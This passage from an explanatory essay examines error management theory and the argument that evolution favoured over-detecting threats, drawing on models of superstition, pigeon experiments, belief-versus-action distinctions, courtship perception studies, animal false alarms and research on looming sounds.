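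Kevin Abbott and Thomas Sherratt, biologists at Carleton University in Ottawa, modelled the idea mathematically in 2011, asking why a learner would not simply test a superstition and drop it. They used a standard puzzle called the two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. *Evolution of superstition* (2011), an account of the model by one of their colleagues, describes a machine with one lever that returns 30 cents for every 25-cent bet and another whose returns the player does not know. Pulling the unknown lever may reveal something better, but it uses up a pull that could have gone to the known one. Abbott and Sherratt worked out the best strategy for a player who revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and counted her as superstitious when she settled on the worse lever.

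An invented example shows how the best strategy can end in a superstition. A hunter performs a small ritual before each hunt and succeeds half the time. The ritual is useless, but she thinks there is an even chance that without it she would succeed on only three hunts in ten. A successful hunt gains her 1 unit and the ritual loses her 0.02. Skipping it gains her 0.02 per hunt if it is useless and loses her 0.18 if it works, so she should give it up only once she is at least 90% sure that it is useless. Each hunt is such weak evidence that she would need about 25 hunts without the ritual, on average, to become that sure. If she has 50 hunts left, giving up the ritual could gain her at most the value of one successful hunt, and six hunts without it would lose her more than that on average if it works. She should therefore keep the ritual, but if she had 1,000 hunts left, she should test it.

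*Evolutionary reasons for believing in luck* (Mills, 2011) reprints an abstract reporting that superstitions are more likely when their drawbacks are small compared with the benefit people expect, and when people start out inclined to believe them. The effect of having more chances to learn depends on what the learner believes at the start. A believer with many trials ahead will probably find out that a charm does nothing. A sceptic with only a few trials ahead will never pick it up, but one with many has enough chances to make it worth trying, and a run of luck may convert her.

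Abbott and Sherratt's hunter can tell her two options apart perfectly, unlike Foster and Kokko's animal, but she has too few trials to learn what each one does. This explains superstitions about ladders and lucky charms much better than confusing one noise with another does. It also weakens the link with the lion, since a missed opportunity in the bandit problem need not be deadly. Peter Killeen, a psychologist who had studied superstition in pigeons, told Mills that the model was elegant but left out the good feeling people get when knocking on wood restores "the semblance of control".

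### What the pigeons were doing

The best-known evidence that animals learn false associations from coincidence comes from *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. He kept eight pigeons hungry, at 75% of their normal weight, and put each in a cage where a hopper offered food for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird did. Six of the eight developed rituals so distinct that two observers could count them and agree exactly. One bird turned anticlockwise, making two or three turns between feeds. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

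Skinner proposed that a bird repeated whatever it happened to be doing when the food came. The next delivery was then more likely to come during the same movement, which strengthened the habit further. One bird had taken to hopping from side to side, and after Skinner stopped the food it made more than 10,000 more hops before it gave up. He wrote that the birds behaved "as if there were a causal relation" between the movement and the food, and compared them with a bowler who twists an arm after letting go of the ball. Since the food came anyway, the birds lost almost nothing by performing the rituals, and Abbott and Sherratt would expect a superstition to last when it does so little harm.

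J. E. R. Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment with more careful records in *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971), noting what each pigeon did during every second between feeds over dozens of daily sessions. They found two kinds of behaviour. Just after eating, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or paced along the wall, and these activities varied from bird to bird. As the next feed approached, nearly all of them pecked. The varied activities look most like Skinner's rituals, but they rarely came right before food, so food can't have been rewarding them. When Staddon and Simmelhag made food depend on pecking, the pattern hardly changed.

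Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that pecking is simply what a hungry pigeon does when it expects food, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment*, points out another problem for Skinner. By his account, every food delivery should have strengthened the response closest to it, yet that response abruptly gave way to pecking. Staddon and Simmelhag also cite an experiment in which pigeons kept pecking a lighted key even though each peck cancelled the food they were about to get. A bird tracking causes, rightly or wrongly, would have stopped. Their own study had only six birds, but it makes Skinner's pigeons poor evidence that animals form false beliefs about cause, or even that they act on false associations.

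In an experiment published in 1978, Killeen tested more directly whether pigeons could tell if their own pecks had caused something. A pigeon pecked at a lit key, which went dark sometimes because of a peck and sometimes by itself. The bird then chose between two side keys. One brought a reward if the bird's peck had turned out the light, and the other if it had not. The pigeons chose correctly 80% to 90% of the time. When Killeen rewarded one answer more than the other, they chose it more often.

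In *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023), Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe repeated the test with six pigeons and varied what happened after the peck. The birds again judged well when a light went out, but they did worse after a three-second blackout and close to chance after food. Skinner's birds were getting food, so Killeen's result may not carry over to them, though eating may also just have made the pigeons forget what came before it. More important for the lion argument, the pigeons had no general bias towards judging that they had caused the event. Their one consistent preference was for the right-hand key, whichever answer it stood for. Gomes-Ng and colleagues call this "somewhat inconsistent" with the idea that evolution predisposed animals to assume causes, which they associate with Foster and Kokko and with Beck and Forstmeier.

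Killeen's pigeons shifted towards the answer with the larger reward, as pb > c implies, and had no reason to favour either answer when the rewards were equal. These results fit an animal that adjusts its choices to what it stands to gain or lose. They count against a fixed inclination to see causes everywhere, which the popular version of the argument needs. People may differ from pigeons. In a similar game with 371 students, described in Live Science's *'It's better to be safe than sorry'*, players were right about 80% of the time but tended to say "I caused it" when unsure, especially after a win.

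### Superstitions that people copy

The animals in these models all learn alone or inherit their habits, but most human superstitions come from other people. Sandberg and Fisher's study of food taboos includes this social learning. Many kitchens in Myanmar have a poster of foods that must not be combined, such as pigeon with pumpkin, beef with star fruit, and jelly with coffee, which are all supposed to be deadly. Nearly all the pairs on the poster are harmless. Sandberg and Fisher simulated how such beliefs form and spread, and found that cultural learning can establish arbitrary rules and make them persist despite contrary evidence.

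One reason is that copying is usually wise. People depend on many practices without understanding how they work, such as the treatment that makes some plants safe to eat, and someone who skipped the steps that seemed pointless could be poisoned. Testing is also hard to justify. A cook with 30 ingredients has 435 possible pairs and loses little by avoiding pigeon with pumpkin, so she is in the same position as the hunter with 50 hunts left. Claiming that something is dangerous also discourages dissent. Sandberg and Fisher quote the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who described attributing danger to something as a way of "putting a subject above dispute".

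Copying can also sustain a superstition that does more harm than good. Sandberg and Fisher mention people who withhold boiled water from patients with fever because a traditional theory classes it as a "hot" food. This does serious harm and has no benefit, so Foster and Kokko's inequality fails. A learner with enough trials of her own would abandon the rule, but someone who learned it from her parents may never test it. In such cases selection may have favoured trusting one's elders, and the explanation need not involve the danger of missing a lion.

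## Acting as if there were a lion versus believing there is one

None of the models so far requires an animal to hold false beliefs. But according to the third premise of the lion argument, over-detection involves belief as well as action.

McKay and Efferson dispute this premise with a deliberately silly example. The actor George Clooney minds a missed chance so much more than a slap in the face that he will approach any woman who has more than a 1% chance of welcoming him. He knows that 2% of women would, so he approaches every woman he meets, and 98% of them slap him. A bystander would think he was deluded, but his beliefs are accurate.

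A forager is in the same position if a miss is 99 times as bad for her as a false alarm, lions make 2% of the rustles in her valley, and all rustles sound alike. She will run from every rustle, and 49 times out of 50 there will be no lion.

### Biased errors and biased beliefs

The word "bias" has two meanings here. A behavioural bias, in McKay and Efferson's sense, is a lopsided pattern of errors, such as many more needless runs than missed lions. We can establish it by counting the errors, without knowing whether the animal thinks at all. Even a winnowing machine, which blows chaff out of wheat, can have one. A farmer who cares more about lost grain than about leftover chaff will set the blower low, so that most of its mistakes are bits of chaff it failed to remove. People have a cognitive bias if their degrees of belief depart systematically from those that Bayes' rule would give them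 on the same evidence.

McKay and Efferson set aside a looser usage in which any leaning counts as a bias. By that standard, doubting that the world will end in the next five minutes is a bias, though an unobjectionable one. A person can also lean toward one answer but err more often toward the other. The forager described earlier with a cost ratio of 20, for example, hardly ever ran, yet she made more false alarms than misses.

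They complain that Haselton and Nettle's 2006 paper first separates errors of belief from errors of action, then conflates them when it defines adopting a belief. On that definition, Haselton and Nettle are right that selection should favour a bias towards the less harmful error. But this claim is not new, because it follows from expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book. The claim that selection distorts the beliefs themselves would be new.

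When one error is worse than the other, an animal's behavior can change a great deal without any distortion of its beliefs. McKay and Efferson model an animal that sometimes chooses badly, especially when its options are close in value, and ask how likely it must think a danger is before it takes the safe option nine times out of ten. With the settings they plot, the threshold is 87% if the two errors are equally bad. It falls to 58% if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, to 29% at five times, and to 8% at twenty times. Much of the drop has already happened when a miss is only twice as bad.

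### Why behaviour doesn't reveal belief

Anyone who hopes to work backwards from jumpy behaviour to the beliefs behind it faces another difficulty, which McKay and Efferson prove with a model that has three moving parts. In lion terms, p is how likely the forager thinks it that a lion is in the grass. Next, q is how likely she thinks it that lions in this valley attack people at all. (If they don't, ignoring one costs her no more than a needless run.) Finally, z is how many times worse than a needless run she thinks it would be to ignore a lion that does attack. Their formula reduces to a simple condition, and she leans towards running when

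p × (2 + q(z − 1)) > 1

Suppose that she puts p at 2%, q at 50% and z at 97. The left side is then exactly 1, and she has no preference between running and staying. Now suppose that selection makes her readier to run. If she comes to think a lion twice as likely, the left side doubles to 2. It also doubles if her beliefs about lions stay the same but she comes to think ignoring an attacker 197 times as bad as a needless run. If she only becomes certain that the local lions attack people, it rises to 1.96. An observer would see almost the same increase in running in each case. She could even come to think a lion half as likely as before and still run more, if z quadrupled. McKay and Efferson conclude that behaviour leaves the underlying beliefs "radically underdetermined", since infinitely many combinations of p, q and z would produce it.

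Two foragers can behave identically even if only one has accurate beliefs. Say a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm for both of them. The first judges the odds of a lion correctly and runs when they are better than 1 to 20. The second runs only if she thinks a lion is more likely than not, but she overestimates the odds by a factor of 20. Both women therefore run from the same rustles.

The two foragers act differently when the stakes change. Suppose the only water lies beyond the grass, a lion would certainly kill them, and going without water carries a 20% risk of death. When the grass rustles and the true odds of a lion are 1 to 20, the accurate forager walks on, because a 4.8% risk of death is smaller than a 20% one. The other believes the risk is 50% and goes without water.

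That is the main reason to doubt that selection would favour distorted beliefs. A threshold affects only one decision, whereas a belief affects many, including some in which a false alarm is worse than a miss. Even with ordinary rustles, the distortion would do harm if the second forager learned to weigh costs properly, because she would then count the cost ratio twice and run at true odds of 1 to 400.

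### What could keep accurate beliefs out of reach

McKay and Efferson argue that, all else equal, the best anyone can do is hold accurate beliefs and choose actions by considering how bad each possible mistake would be. They think the stronger claim requires that something prevented selection from giving people accurate beliefs, an assumption Haselton and Nettle never mention. For example, someone who can't judge when an approaching animal will arrive does better to expect it too early than too late, but someone who can judge it does best to know the right time and leave early.

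They suggest two possible constraints but endorse neither. The first is that one general-purpose mind may handle many kinds of problem, so that being accurate about some makes it worse at others. This is hard to reconcile with the specialised mechanisms that Haselton, Buss and most other evolutionary psychologists favour, since selection could tune each of those separately. The second is that the nerve tissue needed for accurate inference may take too many resources to grow and run.

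In the earlier table, with z at 200, judging loudness saved the forager 186 units in a season compared with running from every rustle. If the machinery for judging loudness uses more than that, she does better to run from everything. With z at 20, the best rule beat never running by only 9 units, so she does better to ignore rustles altogether if the machinery uses more than 9. The resources a brain uses can therefore favour either always running or never running. Neither behaviour requires a false belief, because an animal can follow either rule without any belief about lions.

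In a reply, *The evolution of error* (2013), Johnson, Blumstein, Haselton and colleagues accept that "cautious-action policies" could manage errors without any distortion of belief. A pedestrian who looks both ways on an empty road, for example, may simply have learned how bad it would be not to look. But they argue that minds still needed cognitive biases, for six reasons. Our ancestors lacked information about probabilities and the harm that errors would do, and processing it would have taxed them. A biased mechanism may have needed fewer resources, worked faster, or been easier to evolve from existing parts. Selection may also have settled on a nearby improvement because every route to a better design passed through worse ones.

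These reasons are not equally good. A shortage of information should leave beliefs vague, but doesn't by itself bias them towards lions. The need to respond quickly and with little effort favours a reflex such as a flinch, which need not involve a belief. The last two reasons are the most relevant because they could explain why selection changed the belief instead of the threshold for acting, but they depend on what ancestral brains were like, which is very hard to find out.

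Johnson and colleagues also appeal to evidence that people are poor at Bayesian reasoning, quoting Kahneman and Tversky's claim that man "is not Bayesian at all". This is evidence for some constraint, but reasoning errors can bias people in either direction. A person who ignores base rates, for example, will overrate rare dangers and underrate common ones.

The most concrete case Johnson and colleagues give is overconfidence. In a 2011 model by two of the team, Dominic Johnson and James Fowler, animals that overrate their own strength do well in contests when the prize is large enough compared with the harm from fighting. They behave exactly like rational animals that have full information and add a fixed risk premium to each decision. Johnson and colleagues see this as an advantage for the biased animal, because it needs much less information to do equally well. This at least identifies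 the constraint and explains why a false belief gets round it.

Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, found recent explanations based on overestimating one's chances in a conflict "still lacking in crucial regards". They think biologists need to study how the mechanisms that produce behaviour evolve, along with their constraints. They also note that a cognitive bias is something an individual experiences, which makes evidence about it hard to collect.

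In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009) had already looked for false beliefs that were useful in themselves and were not just cautious policies for action. They concluded that only positive illusions, flattering beliefs about one's own qualities, control and future, qualified. In their response to commentators, *Evolving beliefs*, they report that Haselton and Buss, like Johnson, disagreed and argued that a genuine false belief might produce useful behaviour more effectively than a cautious policy.

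People who overrate themselves may persist longer and intimidate rivals, so a positive illusion can do more than set a threshold for acting. A belief in a lion lacks this advantage because the lion doesn't respond to what its prey believes. A convinced forager might run faster than a doubtful one, which would give conviction some value of its own, but that is a different argument from the one that some errors do more harm than others.

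One version of the third premise lies between these positions. So far a belief has meant a degree of confidence, but people also believe things outright, and for that they need a standard for how much evidence is enough. Fox argues in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt* (2024) that people raise or lower this standard depending on how much an error would harm them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Keith DeRose, who drives past a bank on a Friday, sees long queues and considers returning the next day. Two weeks ago he found the bank open on a Saturday. If little depends on it, he says he knows that it will be open. If an important cheque will bounce unless he pays in money before Monday, he says he doesn't know and goes in to check, although he is just as confident as in the first case.

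Fox thinks that people learn these standards from experience and from others, but inherit the ability to adjust them. He criticises McKay and Efferson for overlooking this possibility. His account also suggests that we can tell belief from precaution by looking for hedging. A man who thinks he has a slim chance with a woman may approach her, but he will watch for signs of disinterest and try not to be presumptuous. A man who is sure of her won't bother. In the same way, a forager who is only being careful will look back to see whether anything came out of the grass.

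### An experiment with red and blue

In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (2020), Efferson, McKay and Fehr tried to separate the effect of costs from the effect of an evolved bias. They ran 20 sessions with 670 people at the University of Zurich. In each of a session's five rounds, a monitor rolled a die out of sight to set the true colour, which was red one time in three and blue otherwise. The other players, usually 34, then guessed the colour one at a time, each after receiving a private signal that was right 60% of the time. They made 3,365 guesses in all.

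In half of the design, a right guess earned 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3. In the other half, the stakes rose to 6 francs when the true colour was red, so a wrong guess left a player 12 francs worse off than a right one when the colour was red, and 6 francs worse off when it was blue. Red stood for the lion. Because red was also half as likely as blue, a player with no signal could expect to earn the same from either guess.

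The experimenters also varied the wording. Some players read that their income would rise or fall. Others read, for red only, "We will reward you" or "We will punish you". This wording changed nobody's payoff, but if people have an evolved readiness to guard against unseen agents, it might activate that readiness and lead them to guess red more often. The experimenters also let some players, but not others, see the earlier guesses.

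Doubling the cost of wrongly guessing blue raised the share of red guesses from 16.9% to 58.8%. Accurate beliefs would predict much of this change. A red signal raises the chance of red from 33% to 43%, and a blue signal lowers it to 25%. With equal stakes, a player should therefore guess blue whatever the signal. With unequal stakes, she should guess red whenever its chance is above 33%, which means following her signal, and the signal will be red about 47% of the time. Players guessed red a little more often than that, but they didn't need a distorted view of the odds to change their guesses as much as they did.

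Efferson and colleagues found no robust effect of the wording in any analysis. Among players who guessed alone with unequal stakes, 55% chose red under either wording. The largest gap appeared when stakes were unequal and players could see one another's guesses, with 65% choosing red under one wording and 57% under the other. A modest effect is still possible. When players guessed alone with equal stakes, the estimated effect was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 points below zero to 8 above.

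They concede that people may have such a bias and that the wording failed to trigger it. The wording was certainly mild, since a "punishment" of a few francs in an economics laboratory is much less frightening than a noise in the dark. The experiment is better evidence that costs are enough to produce lopsided choices than that no evolved bias exists.

Seeing others' guesses hardly changed the average guess, but players leaned strongly towards whatever earlier players had chosen. When the stakes were unequal and favoured one guess while the odds favoured the other, guesses became more alike within groups and more different between them. A group can develop a habit of error in this way even if all its members reason correctly from what they see.

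### When a bias can carry beliefs away from the truth

Efferson and colleagues also worked out how strong a bias in perception must be to mislead someone who keeps learning. Suppose a forager wants to know whether a lion has moved into her valley, and none has. Every day she gets a sign, such as a mark in the dust. She thinks she reads signs correctly with probability r, but her bias makes the share of harmless signs she mistakes for a lion's larger than she supposes by an amount a.

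Let P be her present belief that there is a lion. If there is one, she expects a share r of signs to look like a lion's, and if there is none, a share 1 − r. Overall she expects a share of (1 − r) + P(2r − 1). The share she actually sees is (1 − r) + a. Her belief rises, on average, when lion-like signs come more often than she expects, which is when

P < a / (2r − 1)

Efferson and colleagues derive this condition in the supplement to their paper, where it also holds for people who learn by watching one another's choices. If a is zero, the condition is never met, so an unbiased learner's beliefs move towards the truth on average.

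Suppose she thinks she reads signs correctly 60% of the time, so she expects harmless signs to fool her 40% of the time, but they really fool her 60% of the time. Then a is 0.2, the right-hand side is 1, and her belief in the lion keeps rising towards certainty. Now suppose she thinks she is right 90% of the time, but harmless signs fool her 20% of the time instead of the 10% she expects. The right-hand side is then 0.125. Her belief tends to rise when it is below 12.5% and fall when it is above, so she never quite rules out the lion but doesn't become convinced of it either.

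In general, a bias leads to conviction only if harmless signs look like a lion's at least as often as she would expect a real lion's signs to. Efferson and colleagues rule this out for someone who trusts her senses 90% of the time, because they cap a at 0.1 in that case. But their own definition allows a to reach 0.9, so she too could become convinced, though only if the bias makes at least 90% of harmless signs look like a lion's.

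A moderate bias would leave only a lingering suspicion, so the firm convictions on Shermer's list would need either a very strong bias or some other source. Efferson and colleagues advise experimenters to look for biases in people whose beliefs are already close to the truth, because there even a weak bias will pull beliefs in the wrong direction.

### Men's judgements of women's interest

Error management theory began with courtship, and its best-known test is still how men judge women's sexual interest. This test is useful for the third premise because researchers ask people what they think is going on. A man's rating of a woman's interest on a questionnaire is closer to a belief than a decision to approach her in a bar, and he loses nothing by answering honestly.

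The research goes back to the psychologist Antonia Abbey. According to *The Relationship Between Men's Self-Perceived Attractiveness and Ratings of Women's Sexual Intent* (2025), she and some friends were chatting with two men at a bar and had to excuse themselves when the men misread their friendliness. In her 1982 experiment, pairs of strangers, each a man and a woman, talked while another man and woman secretly watched. The male observers saw more sexual intent in the women than the female observers did. Haselton and Buss found a similar difference with a questionnaire in 2000.

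McKay and Efferson accept that results like these reflect more than behaviour. If a man and a woman watch the same conversation and come to different conclusions, at least one of them seems to have a cognitive bias. But they note that men and women grow up with different experiences, so the two might start from different but reasonable expectations, and both could be reasoning well. They don't claim that this is so, and they find Haselton and Buss's evidence against a related idea convincing.

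However, a difference between men's and women's estimates doesn't show which sex is mistaken. In *Do Men Overperceive Women's Sexual Interest?* (2015), Carin Perilloux and Robert Kurzban found, as earlier studies had, that men rated women's sexual intentions higher than women rated their own. But when women judged what other women intended, their estimates were about as high as the men's. Perilloux and Kurzban suggested that women understate their own interest and that men may be reading it more or less correctly.

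Damian Murray and colleagues, including Haselton, answered in 2017 with a preregistered study, in which they committed to their predictions before collecting the data. They tested the two explanations against each other and concluded that men do overestimate women's intent. The dispute is hard to settle because every measure of a woman's intentions relies on what she or someone else reports.

Some of the supporting evidence also concerns behaviour. In 2003 Haselton surveyed women about occasions when men had misread them. Fox objects that the women could judge only by what the men did, and a man who thinks he has a slim chance will act much like one who is sure the woman is interested. McKay and Efferson make the same point about Clooney, and it applies to any survey that infers men's beliefs from women's accounts.

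Another difficulty is that men seem to see more sexuality in people generally, a pattern that had already appeared in Haselton and Buss's first study. *Instrumental Flirting* (2023) describes a meta-analysis by La France and colleagues, which statistically pooled the results of many studies. In face-to-face interactions, men perceived more sexuality than women did in both male and female targets. Overrating other men's sexual interest would not help a man avoid missing opportunities with women, so a general difference in outlook fits these results better than a bias specific to courtship.

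People may also project their own feelings onto others. Samara, Roth and Kret (2021) studied this with speed-dating in *The Role of Emotion Projection, Sexual Desire, and Self-Rated Attractiveness*. They describe two rival explanations of why men overestimate a partner's interest. One is that people read their own interest into a partner, and the other is that the bias follows from how they go about finding partners. If men are on average more interested, projection alone would produce the sex difference. Haselton's side could answer that selection made men optimistic by way of projection. Johnson and colleagues similarly say of the whole debate that biologists tend to ask what a bias is for and psychologists how it works.

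That answer doesn't fit every case. *Love Through a Distorted Lens* (2026) reports that women can project their own inclinations onto other women, and so see romance in ambiguous encounters where they are only observers. The observer has no opportunity of her own to miss. *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age* (2026), a review of the field, still lists error management as one explanation, along with faulty processing of social cues and the way the media portray women.

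The companion prediction, that women underrate men's commitment, has mixed support. Fox cites one study in which women past the menopause did not show the bias, and another in which it was absent among women who strongly wanted a committed relationship. He takes this as a sign that women learn the bias from their circumstances. But the bias could equally be inherited and adjust to circumstances, since a woman who can no longer become pregnant has less to fear from a false promise. In either case, women's doubts seem to depend on how much an error would harm them now, which would not be true of a fixed distortion of belief left over from the past.

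## Alarm calls, snakes and approaching sounds: evidence from threats

Courtship is not an ideal test of the lion argument, because a man who misreads a smile is in no danger. The argument should be strongest where failing to notice a threat can be fatal, as with predators, snakes and things coming towards us in the dark.

### How often animals flee from nothing

Many animals raise more false alarms than true ones. *Why prey animals often see threats where there are none*, an article in The Conversation by biologists who had reviewed the research, reports that more than half of all alarms in greylag goose flocks happen when no predator is near. The share is above 70% for the Guianan cock-of-the-rock, a South American bird, and above 75% for willow tits and semipalmated sandpipers.

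We would expect such figures from Nesse's smoke detector principle, but they don't show that these birds have low thresholds, since even an animal that is slow to flee makes mostly needless flights when predators are rare. We also need to know how many harmless things the birds ignore. There is at least a hint for willow tits, which call at most of the large objects that pass overhead, including crows and planes, so they can't be ignoring many. A low threshold makes sense for willow tits because predators usually ambush them, and they are unlikely to escape an ambush.

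Sooty mangabeys, a West African monkey species, seem to grow out of their false alarms. *Comprehension of own and other species' alarm calls* describes 310 hours of following individual monkeys, which were the first to raise the alarm in 86 encounters. In 23 of these, they were probably calling at something harmless. Young juveniles raised the alarm 0.58 times an hour and adults 0.16 times. More than half of the young juveniles' calls were at harmless animals and objects, whereas adults called mostly at real threats. A young monkey that can't yet tell an eagle from a harmless bird may benefit from calling at both. But if over-detection fades as the monkey learns, an inherited readiness to see danger need not make adults see too much of it.

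### Whether false alarms follow risk and cost

A better test is whether false alarms rise and fall as the threshold rule predicts. The Conversation lists three influences on false alarms: how clear the signs of a predator are, how vulnerable the animal is, and how much it loses by calling or fleeing.

The evidence on how clearly animals can see a threat fits the evolutionary explanation well. Bumblebees that had met well-camouflaged crab spiders gave more false alarms than bees that had not. Beauchamp watched semipalmated sandpipers over two years as they rested on the shore during migration, and found more false alarms in poor light. He chose resting birds because they lose only the energy of the flight when they flee and have no food to gain by faking an alarm.

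The evidence on the energy needed for flight also fits, with one complication. Sandpipers double their weight before they migrate, so each flight takes more energy, which should raise their threshold for fleeing. According to The Conversation, false alarms did become rarer as the birds grew heavier. Beauchamp's abstract is muddled on this point, since it lists false alarms as more frequent later in the stopover but then explains why the birds became less responsive. He also considers whether the birds had grown used to harmless disturbances, but that would not explain the effect of light. Redshanks, which are European waders, took flight more readily late in the winter, and the researchers attributed this to a lower risk of starvation by then.

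The feeding time lost to a false alarm also varies a great deal between species. Greylag geese lose 19 minutes on average, while Collop and colleagues measured losses of 27 to 75 seconds for waders on the Wash. If both faced the same danger, a goose should need much better evidence than a wader before it takes off.

The results on vulnerability are mixed. Willow tits fit the expectation that animals with little chance of escape should be the most easily alarmed. But *Eavesdropping and contagious alarming in bird communities* reports the reverse across a range of bird species that heard recordings of other species' alarms. Species that lose more of their number to birds of prey were less likely to call in response (a standardised coefficient of −0.32, where 0 would mean no relationship), and agile species were more likely to (0.26). A call may give away the caller's position, so a vulnerable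 bird could be just as alarmed and keep quiet. Beauchamp also notes a puzzling result in redshanks, whose false alarms fell relative to real attacks on rainy days, when they should feel in more danger. Trimmer and colleagues' model, in which constant danger makes boldness the better policy, might account for some of this, but these studies weren't designed to test it.

Living in a group makes false alarms more frequent. Suppose that each of 100 birds has a 1% chance of mistaking a passing gull for a hawk, and that the whole flock flies whenever one bird does. The flock will then fly from 63% of passing gulls. If the others wait until two birds have flown, the figure falls to 26%, and if they wait for three, it falls to 8%. Redshanks behave similarly, following at once when several birds take off together but looking around first when only one does. Florida Atlantic University's *Wild Animals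 Stop the Spread of Socially Transmitted Misinformation* describes video recordings in which reef fish often bolted with no predator present, but the alarm rarely spread to more than a few others. Some rodents, crows and monkeys remember which companions have been unreliable and stop responding to them.

Selection has favoured ways of checking whether a threat is real, as well as readiness to flee. A lone forager who hears a single rustle has no companions to consult, so the lion in the grass is a special case even among threats.

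### Sounds that approach

In humans, the most studied case is auditory looming, the way people hear approaching sounds. In a 1998 experiment by the psychologist John Neuhoff, 12 listeners heard tones that grew louder or softer by the same amount, and judged that the ones that grew louder had changed more. In his later work, listeners judged how far away a moving sound was when it stopped, and placed approaching sounds nearer than departing ones that had stopped at the same distance. People asked when an unseen object will reach them also tend to answer too early.

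Neuhoff (2016), in *Looming sounds are perceived as faster than receding sounds*, explains these findings by error management, because expecting an object too early is safer than expecting it too late. He adds that people judge arrival fairly accurately when they can see the object. This fits the first premise of the lion argument, since the bias appears where the evidence is poor.

In his 2016 experiments, people listened over headphones to a simulated object passing two metres from them at about 34, 45 or 56 miles an hour. The 77 people in the first analysis estimated the speed of approaching objects at 39.1 miles an hour on average and that of departing ones at 32.2. The gap was just under half a standard deviation for objects that came close, and less than a third as large for distant ones. In a second experiment, each of 200 people heard only approaching or only departing objects, so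 that they could not guess the hypothesis. Those who heard approaching objects still gave higher estimates (36.3 miles an hour against 27.6), but direction explained only about 2% of the variation.

The true average speed was 44.7 miles an hour, so listeners underestimated the speed of both approaching and departing objects, but less so for approaching ones. For approaching objects that came close, their average estimate of 45.9 was almost exactly right. They could also tell apart the three speeds of approaching objects but not of departing ones. This looks like better sensitivity to approaching things, which is useful but isn't the over-detection the lion argument requires. Neuhoff relies only on the comparison between directions because people are poor at estimating speed in numbers, but that comparison can't show which estimate is biased.

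Rhesus monkeys respond similarly, turning towards rising tones for longer than falling ones. Again, this shows that they pay more attention to approaching sounds, but not whether they misjudge them.

Another finding seems to give more direct support to the argument about which errors do more harm. *Strength and Physical Fitness Predict the Perception of Looming Sounds* (2012), by Neuhoff and two colleagues, reports that less fit listeners responded sooner to approaching sounds and left a larger margin of safety. The theory predicts this, because slow runners need more time to escape. But a slow runner with perfectly accurate hearing should also respond sooner. An early response therefore need not involve a false belief, an objection McKay and Efferson make about looming in general.

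### Does the ear need an evolved bias?

The asymmetry between rising and falling sounds is one of the more reliable findings in this literature, so the dispute is about its cause. *Perceptual overestimation of rising intensity* reports that 30 listeners still showed it when the experimenters replaced the changing sound with one that does not resemble a moving object: two steady half-second sounds, the first at the starting level and the second at the final level.

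Kolarik, Koblitz and colleagues offer a simpler explanation in *A loudness model for time-varying sounds predicts asymmetries in estimates of loudness* (2026). They blindfolded ten people and played them two-second tones that rose or fell by 15 decibels. Like Neuhoff's listeners, they rated rising tones as changing more than falling ones, especially when the tones were loud. A standard model of loudness, which engineers use for any sound, predicted the ratings without reference to danger.

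In the model, the loudness a person experiences follows the incoming sound with a slight delay. If L is the present loudness and S is what the ear is receiving, then every thousandth of a second

L becomes L + k × (S − L)

where k is 0.045 when the sound is getting louder and 0.033 when it is getting softer. Loudness therefore builds up faster than it fades. Kolarik and colleagues assumed that listeners compare the loudness near the start with the loudness near the end. A tone that begins loud has not reached its full loudness in the first instants, so someone who judges it then will underrate how loud it was, and therefore how far it fell. A tone that begins softly has much less loudness to build up, so the same delay matters less.

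The predictions correlated almost perfectly with the ratings, at 0.99 when listeners spoke their answers and 0.98 when they moved a slider. These figures slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Kolarik and colleagues chose the moment of the first judgement, 85 milliseconds into the tone, to get the best fit, and then fitted a straight line to only eight averages for each way of answering. The model also accounts for only about a quarter of the effect in a related earlier experiment, where listeners needed a falling tone to be about 4 decibels stronger than a rising one before the two sounded equally loud overall.

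In another experiment, the same group had people judge the distance of approaching and departing sounds. As the evolutionary account predicted, listeners judged approaching sounds to be nearer, and the difference was larger at close range. Two other predictions failed. The difference was no larger for tones than for noise, though a tone is a better sign of a single object, and listeners didn't think that approaching sounds had travelled farther.

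Merz, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *No error on the side of safety*, tested the account another way. If people exaggerate an approach, they should hear a rising tone as ending louder than it did. In two experiments, 30 and 32 students heard a tone rise or fall by 15 decibels, then, a quarter of a second later, a steady tone that was as loud as the end of the first, slightly louder or slightly softer. They said whether the two matched. The researchers scored the answers from +1, if students matched only tones shifted in the direction of change (louder after a rise, softer after a fall), to −1, if they matched only tones shifted the other way.

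In the first experiment, the score was −0.27 for rising tones and −0.29 for falling ones, so students heard rising tones as ending softer than they actually did. Some of this error was unrelated to movement, since people also remembered steady loud tones as softer than they were. After the second experiment measured and subtracted that tendency, the score was 0.01 for rising tones, which is almost perfectly accurate, and −0.41 for falling tones, which students heard as ending louder than they did.

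These results suggest that the difference between approaching and departing sounds comes from people misjudging the departing ones. The evolutionary account did not predict this. Hearing a departing lion as nearer than it is also errs on the side of safety, but an account that can accommodate an error in either direction is hard to test. Merz and colleagues suggest instead that people expect sounds to change at a certain speed and misjudge those that don't. They propose that approaching sounds are much less distorted because they attract more attention, but they have not yet tested the part about attention.

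*Cortical signatures of auditory looming bias show cue-specific adaptation* compares newborns with young adults on identical sounds. In *From Innate Bias to Learned Cues*, Greif, Ignatiadis and colleagues (2026) summarise its finding that changes in intensity produce the bias even in sleeping newborns, while changes in a sound's spectrum, which depend mainly on how the outer ear filters it, produce the bias only in adults. The intensity result doesn't favour the evolutionary account over the loudness model, because a newborn's sense of loudness may also build up and fade unevenly.

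In a 2017 experiment that Kolarik and colleagues discuss, adults showed the bias when the experimenters changed only the spectrum and kept loudness almost constant. The loudness model cannot explain this result, which is the best evidence that people favour approaching sounds as such. Newborns do not show the bias for spectral changes. People may acquire it through experience, or it may be an inherited trait that appears later in life.

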